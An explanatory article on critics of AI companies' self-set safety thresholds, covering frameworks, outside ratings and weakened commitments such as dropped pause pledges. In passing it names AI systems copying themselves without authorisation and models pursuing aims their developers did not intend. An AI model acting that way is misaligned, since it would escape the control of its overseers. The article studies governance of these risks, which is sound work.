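# Critics of developer self-regulation as a basis for AI red lines

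## How company-set thresholds work and what critics object to

In AI governance, a red line is an absolute limit on what AI systems do or on how people build and use them. For example, a red line could prohibit AI systems from copying themselves without human authorisation, or prohibit people from giving them authority to launch nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such prohibitions internationally. Governments have already outlawed a few uses of AI, such as social scoring in the European Union. But for the most dangerous abilities of the most advanced models, the companies that build them have drawn many of the detailed lines.

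Companies draw these lines in safety frameworks, their published policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each centres on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the ideal form as an if-then pair: if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, a measurable standard of protection must be in place, and a developer that cannot meet the standard should pause. A threshold is weaker than a red line because developers expect their models to reach it eventually and may carry on once the safeguards are ready. Only the commitment to halt when safeguards fall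 short works like a prohibition.

METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models, first proposed policies of this type, as OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI adopted one before the end of the year. The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check its own models against them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the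 risk below the threshold. The text contains no penalty for breaking these promises.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed the thresholds as "red lines" in the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. More companies signed later, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with published frameworks. Six signatories had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had issued documents that covered some of the same topics. At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds of their own, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

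### One threshold, from wording to release

A developer worried that its next model might help a novice make a biological weapon could adopt the rule "No advising on weapons of mass destruction." But the rule is hard to apply, because a chemistry teacher and a terrorist may ask the same question. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council point out that what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

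Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a novice could already have found and used would not qualify. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared this wording with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and found that all three describe roughly the same danger.

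Next the company tests the model. The ideal experiment would give some novices the model and others only the internet, then see how far each group got towards a weapon. Nobody can run that to the end, so developers test pieces of the task. Anterola and colleagues express the difficulty with a simple product. If an attack has *k* stages, and *p*ᵢ is the chance of completing stage *i* given success at every earlier one, then

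P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

The product stays small as long as any one factor is near zero. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some laboratory knowledge, and developers have no agreed way to test the later, more physical stages. Leading models score about 52 percent on one virology test, compared with roughly 22 percent for human experts, but this does not show whether a novice with such a model could produce a weapon.

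Each company judges whether its own models have crossed its thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic declared its lower biological threshold provisionally crossed for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated the model as if it did. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own threshold. These verdicts need not conflict, since the models were different, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they differed because of the models, the tests or how cautious each company chose to be.

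The verdict determines which safeguards apply. At the High level, OpenAI requires protection against model theft and misuse before external release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The Critical threshold covers more extreme abilities, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. At that level, the 2025 text calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, so the company also decides the condition for ending the halt.

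### Five powers

Setting and enforcing a red line involves five powers: writing the line, measuring the model, judging whether the model has crossed the line, amending the line, and punishing a breach. In a purely voluntary scheme, the company holds the first four powers, and nobody has the power to punish a breach.

A company that sets its own threshold also decides how much danger is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recounts that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, without giving a probability of harm. When a company uses a word like "meaningful" in a threshold, it makes a decision about other people's safety without having to state it as a number.

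Some companies share the work of measuring and judging with others. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly separates the people who build a model from those who check the case for its safety. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, and its new authority comes from a policy that Anthropic can rewrite.

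The biological threshold shows why it matters who can amend the rules. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that its upper threshold, for help with novel weapons, had a wording problem. Read literally, the threshold described "significant help" that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave. Anthropic held that this reading missed the risk it had in mind, and said that it would probably revise the text. It issued a revised threshold on May 26. The change may well have been sensible, since a threshold that many models already meet gives little warning of new risks. Still, Anthropic decided what the threshold should have meant when it might itself have been in breach.

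That revision produced the eighth version of Anthropic's policy in under three years; an earlier one, in February 2026, had dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI likewise calls its framework a "living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the framework after a model named Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold and would need stronger safeguards. A rewrite can tighten a rule as easily as loosen it, but in either case OpenAI was testing the model, deciding whether it met the threshold and redrafting the framework within the same few weeks.

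A company that breaks its commitments may lose staff, customers or its good reputation. These are real penalties, but no one is responsible for imposing them.

### Legitimacy and enforceability

Critics object to this arrangement on two grounds. One is legitimacy, or whether a body has the right to set a limit on behalf of the people exposed to the risk. The law scholar Gilad Abiri makes this objection in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). Abiri was writing about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of the values it wants its model to have, but the reasoning also applies to safety frameworks. Abiri grants that Anthropic is open about its intentions, but argues that publishing a document neither authorises the company nor makes it answerable to the people affected.

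Abiri's evidence is a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution. The result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by roughly half. This is weaker evidence of disagreement over biological weapons, because hardly anyone wants AI to help make them. The public might still disagree with a developer about how much remaining risk to tolerate in exchange for a useful model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that technologists are setting these risk tolerances, which should come from democratic deliberation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that risk tolerance differs between institutions and countries, and cites a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. The survey shows that experts distrust the present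 arrangement, but it does not give any particular third party a mandate.

The other objection is that thresholds are hard to enforce, because outsiders struggle to detect breaches and impose consequences. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, which makes breaches hard to detect. Imposing consequences is harder still. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. They find that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That access should make breaches easier to find, but it does not give evaluators the authority to stop anything.

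The two objections call for different remedies. California's SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that violates its own published framework. Such a law can make a threshold enforceable, but the company still sets the threshold, and the people exposed to the risk gain no say in it. Conversely, a parliament could debate and adopt a threshold for biological risk but leave compliance voluntary, which would give the threshold a public mandate without making it enforceable.

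A legitimate red line is also not necessarily a strict one. Abiri recounts how the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, and how Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri argues that such questions should not depend on the courage of one chief executive. That seems right, but in this dispute the company defended the limits and an arm of an elected government wanted them removed. Anyone who would give public authorities the power to draw red lines has to accept that those authorities may draw them more loosely than a company would.

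The critics want different things. Rating organisations such as SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study, score the frameworks and press companies to improve them; SaferAI gave the best of the twelve 34 percent. Campaigners want states to take over. Pillay (2025), in *The time for AI self-regulation is over*, reported the view behind the Global Call that piecemeal self-regulation is not enough. However, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* itself asks governments to "build upon and enforce" voluntary commitments, and OpenAI's chief scientist is among its signatories. Governance scholars, including Abiri and the Rosenbacke group, ask who should hold authority. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes one possible division of labour, in which policymakers, regulators and experts set the red lines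 and developers must prove that their systems will not cross them.

### The case for self-regulation

The case for letting developers set thresholds first rests partly on what they know. Anthropic's trouble with its own wording supports this case. If a legislature had enacted the same sentence, many models already on the market might have been unlawful on a literal reading, and correcting the mistake could have taken far longer than a month. Outsiders also don't have a better number to offer. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common quantitative threshold for biological risk, they found too little evidence to support one.

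Developers' expertise does not have to give them sole control, however, because an outside body can also take measurements if it has access to the model. The research institute RAND, for example, ran a controlled test comparing attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in viability for the models of the time.

Speed is a stronger argument for self-regulation. Companies had frameworks in place in 2023, before any law required one. Rules fixed in statute also go out of date quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this will soon happen to any legal trigger tied to the characteristics of today's leading models, because developers update models almost weekly. The paper still proposes regulation, but of the firm as a whole. The argument is therefore an objection to badly designed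 law more than to law in general.

Company policies can also serve as working drafts for regulation. Anthropic has said from the start that it wanted its policy to be "exportable", and to a large extent this has happened. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require frameworks of the kind that companies first wrote voluntarily, and when OpenAI (2026) explained how it would meet those requirements, it drew on relevant parts of its existing Preparedness Framework. In the UK Government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, two supporters predicted that regulation would follow. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to the developer xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would obviously have to follow them. OpenAI now asks for regulation itself, urging governments in *Democratic governance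 of frontier AI, part II* to establish consensus safeguards at once and strengthen them as capabilities grow.

The case for company-set thresholds is hard to dismiss when it treats them as a first stage of regulation, since few critics would prefer that the frameworks had never existed. The remaining dispute is over what happens when lawmakers take them up. A legislature that adopts a company's threshold also adopts the company's view of how much risk is tolerable, unless it reconsiders that question itself.

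## What outside ratings of company frameworks found

No public authority grades safety frameworks, so non-profits and individuals grade them instead. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, has produced the most detailed ratings. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings were meant "to fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments (*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

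SaferAI's first round of ratings, in October 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic scored highest and xAI lowest, with zero out of five. By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to 65 criteria, and Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that even companies known for promoting safety were far from having strong risk management. The 2024 scores are not directly comparable with later ones, because the first round also counted research papers and other publications, while the later study counts only the frameworks.

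### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

In the full study, Stelling and colleagues apply the 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria come from industries with long experience of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones it has not thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it turns that into thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

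A framework scores between 0 percent (no mention) and 100 percent (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company that disputes a score can see which passage it was based on.

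Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, which gives

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25,

or 34 percent after rounding. That was the highest score of the twelve. The table shows how some of the others did, in percent.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
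| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best practice combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The last row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This comparison partly addresses the complaint that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational, but the median company scores only a third of what it could score by adopting its competitors' best practices. The comparison may make the industry look slightly better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies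 may face less pressure to keep their promises.

### What the scores mean for red lines

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. A complete definition would combine a severity with a probability, for example less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not specify what probability of such harm is unacceptable. Meta scored 75 percent for describing in words the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, but only 22 percent for risk tolerance as a whole. Google DeepMind declined to set criteria for acceptable risk for its thresholds on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), saying those thresholds were still exploratory.

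Almost no company scored above zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. This matters for the legitimacy objection, because a company that sets its risk tolerance without consulting outsiders can hardly claim that society has agreed to the limit.

The frameworks also lack numerical standards for safeguards. None requires, for example, that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) succeed. An outsider might therefore agree with a company that its model had crossed a threshold but be unable to tell whether the company's response was good enough.

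The wording on pauses also gives companies wide discretion. Only four scored as high as 50 percent for their commitment to halt. OpenAI promised to halt at its Critical threshold but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only where a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so an equally dangerous rival model could release Meta from the promise. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic, the fourth, has since dropped the commitment that earned its score.

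Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent for these procedures. But few gave anyone independent the power to object. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. At OpenAI, a board committee could review decisions and the board could reverse them, but leadership could act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group.

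Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently help companies learn more than they help outsiders hold companies to account. They also suggest why some gaps are more excusable than others. A company might be excused for not publishing the probability of an AI catastrophe, because reliable methods for estimating it may not exist yet. Even the best existing practices on risk analysis add up to only 39 percent. The lack of internal auditors at so many companies is harder to excuse, because they could copy the risk committees and auditors that banks and airlines have long had.

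### Two broader scorecards

Zach Stein-Perlman alone ran AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that judged companies' conduct as well as their promises. Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies in categories that included planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks. Google DeepMind led on planning with 26 percent, followed by Anthropic with 14, while OpenAI scored zero. On sharing information, Anthropic had 35 percent, OpenAI 32 and Google DeepMind 13. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover what companies have done since. A scorecard run by one person can lapse at any time, and nobody has a duty to replace it.

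The broadest rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. It then gave the material to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain results.

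Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Anthropic earned a B- for safety frameworks, whereas no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Still, the reviewers found many of the same faults in the frameworks as SaferAI had: thresholds without numbers, weak independent oversight and, at four leading companies, weakened pledges to pause. Biological thresholds also require human uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model's help, but the reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship model under review.

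### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings differ on which companies are ahead. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count work outside the framework, such as safety research, so Google DeepMind could have the better overall record even if Meta has the better framework.

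SaferAI's ranking also depends heavily on how it weights the dimensions. Without governance, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at about 23 percent, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, would drop from third place to fifth. The study discloses in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some suspicion. The finding that scores are low is much more robust. No company reached 50 percent in any of the four dimensions, so no reweighting could lift a company to 50 percent overall.

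A larger problem is that SaferAI scores companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with careful internal practices but a thin framework will score too low, and one that ignores its impressive promises will score too high. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. SaferAI responds that companies should make these commitments public. This defence is less convincing if the aim is to judge which company is safest, but it is reasonable for judging whether a framework could serve as a red line, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a practice they don't know about.

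The study also checks whether a commitment exists without judging its quality. A company that announced it would accept a one-in-ten chance each year of killing a million people would score well for stating its risk tolerance precisely. That precision would make the threshold easier to enforce, but a high score would not show that the threshold was acceptable to anyone else.

Some of the numbers are unstable or out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which used an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria, gave xAI 57 percent for setting a risk tolerance, while the later study gave it 13 percent. xAI had replaced its framework in the meantime, but the new text may not account for the whole fall, because the study does not list risk tolerance among the changes that lowered xAI's score. The claim that every company scores below 25 percent holds for the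 later study but not for the earlier scores. Anthropic's 34 percent is for its May 2025 framework. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, the last from July 2026. SaferAI also updated its ratings that month, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the study's figures are best read as a record of the earlier frameworks.

The institute's index is more recent but harder to check, because the institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential. Outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed or which indicators influenced them. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Small changes in grade deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute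 had added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions.

The index's neutrality is also open to question. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some are campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation. One indicator tracks whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another tracks whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A developer could reject the call, ignore the survey and still have well-designed thresholds. Mistral, which came last, did not answer the survey, and the index criticises its leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly notes that the panel's criticism of defence work is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.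 These objections affect the overall grades more than the grades for safety frameworks, because the disputed indicators belong to other domains. Mistral would have failed on frameworks anyway because it had not published one.

The three scorecards are also not independent of one another. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. It also built on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. So when the index and SaferAI both report that thresholds lack numbers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. This finding needs little corroboration, though, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

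### Whether companies act on outside findings

Ratings have no legal force, so they can change a company's behaviour only through its reputation. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But in their own study, the two companies that revised their frameworks while it was under way, xAI and Google DeepMind, both scored lower on several criteria afterwards.

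A test of the model itself might be harder to ignore than a score for a document. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that many questions remained about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The Future of Life Institute gives some grounds for those doubts. It reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, and that OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Testing at that stage can still inform the decision whether to release the model, but it can't prevent harm from the company's earlier internal use.

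*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens after outsiders report a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what counted as a credible safety hazard, and picked out 211 adverse findings that might point to one. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

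For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent, the researchers identified no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower than 86 percent. Nobody outside the companies can say how much lower. This uncertainty is itself a serious weakness for enforceability, because the findings concerned the kinds of danger that developers had promised to manage, and in most cases the public cannot confirm that they did.

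Governments did not make up for the gaps in companies' responses. The study found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if formal procedures governed how evaluators get access, how companies reply and fix problems, and how the fixes are checked.

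## What the record of revised and broken commitments shows

A safety framework is largely a set of promises about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all rewritten their frameworks, and several of the new promises are weaker than the old ones. Outsiders need a way to tell whether a change corrects a badly designed rule or abandons a good one that had become inconvenient.

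### Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the safeguards for each. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

Anthropic's promise to restrict itself always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. If it used this exception, Anthropic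 would also press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the pause commitment. The company promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals did, but stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default used to be demanding safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. The default is now a lower level of safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

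Anthropic also raised its threshold for models that automate AI research. Previously, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under the new threshold, the model must be able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic then commits only to pursue relevant goals from its own roadmap.

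In return, Anthropic offered more openness. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months that would assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explain why it went ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other areas, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic later changed its policy on outside review and the biological threshold but did not restore the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to do so in the Summer 2026 index.

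One of Anthropic's main reasons for version 3.0 was that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped governments would help by the time models became this capable, but found that politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. It also cited RAND's judgement that the highest standard of security for models is not yet possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

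The other reason, as Williams and Freund summarise the argument, was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if that would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests were inconclusive enough to leave plenty of room for such a bias. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not show that it is high. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

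The argument from competition is credible, but it has no obvious limit, because a leading developer will nearly always have some less careful rival. It also implies that Anthropic should campaign hard for binding rules, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less than its own argument requires. The argument about candour comes close to the critics' own point. If a developer is tempted to overlook a crossed threshold, someone else could judge whether the model has crossed it. That would remove the temptation and keep the safeguards. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisation existed to carry out broad outside reviews. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create one by committing to use it.

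The thresholds did change Anthropic's behaviour while the company could readily meet their requirements. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. It describes the cost of meeting the standard as reasonable. But it dropped the pause commitment before reaching the levels it thought it might be unable to meet alone.

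### The charge of broken trust

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. The evidence includes a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it.

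Hubinger replies that the comment was about where the lines were, not whether they would ever move. The policy always allowed for revision. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, says the company misjudged what the political environment would be by now.

The critics object that Anthropic gained goodwill from a promise that turned out to be much weaker than its staff had made it sound. Habryka still thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable, and thezvi prefers an open retreat to a silent one. Habryka's account of private conversations is only his own recollection, but Hubinger's remark is public.

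Williams and Freund viewed version 3.0 negatively at first, but came to view it more positively. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer something else. They prefer the last option, but worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

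Their defence of the change does little to support company-set red lines. They were less worried than other critics partly because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. If they were right, the public lost little in February 2026, but only because the original commitment had offered little protection.

### Quieter revisions and missing documents

Google DeepMind and xAI explained their revisions far less. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's.

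| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: cyberattack | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind: who decides | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
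| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to it | No commitment; xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted documents |
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Immediately | "May notify" |

The "2x" was only an example, and the speed of AI research is hard to measure. Still, it gave outsiders a specific number to debate, whereas almost any result can be described as either above or below "substantial". xAI's change from "would" to "may" matters more, because a company that says it "may" do something does not break its commitment by not doing it. Google DeepMind loosened some of its rules but also strengthened its framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits the updated version with covering manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

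The companies may have had good reasons for some of these edits, and a company can simplify its public text while making its internal practice stricter. But neither company published a change log with its reasons, so outsiders had to find the differences themselves and guess at the motives.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also narrowed the scope of its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Stelling and colleagues reported that an earlier version of the framework had included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, and they found little evidence of such work in any company's current commitments.

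Other failures, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card, involved no rewriting. Several Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), never published the frameworks they had promised by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute was still asking both companies to publish one in July 2026. It asked the same of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but they had not signed at Seoul and so broke no promise. A missing document is easy to detect, yet more than a year after the deadline nobody had made the missing signatories comply.

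### How competitor-relative clauses can lower standards together

Several frameworks make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced that it would revise the framework but did not mention this clause.

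Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition works similarly. Withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available, so each clause sounds reasonable on its own, but problems arise when every developer follows the same reasoning.

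A toy example with invented numbers shows how. Three developers, A, B and C, each start at a risk level of 1. The rule is that a developer may go one unit above its riskiest rival:

new risk level ≤ riskiest rival's level + 1.

They take turns, and each uses its full allowance.

| Round | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
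| 3 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |

Nobody breaks the rule, and each developer can truthfully say that it added only one unit to the most dangerous level already present. Yet total risk rises by nine units in every later round, without limit. A fixed ceiling of 2 would have held the total at 6.

The exact wording of the clause matters a lot. If developers may match their riskiest rival but not exceed it, and C starts at 4 while A and B start at 1, the total rises from 6 to 12 and stays there. Standards still fall to the level of the worst developer, but no further. OpenAI's clause resembles this milder rule if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's is closer to the first rule if the company accepts a small increase over its competitors each time.

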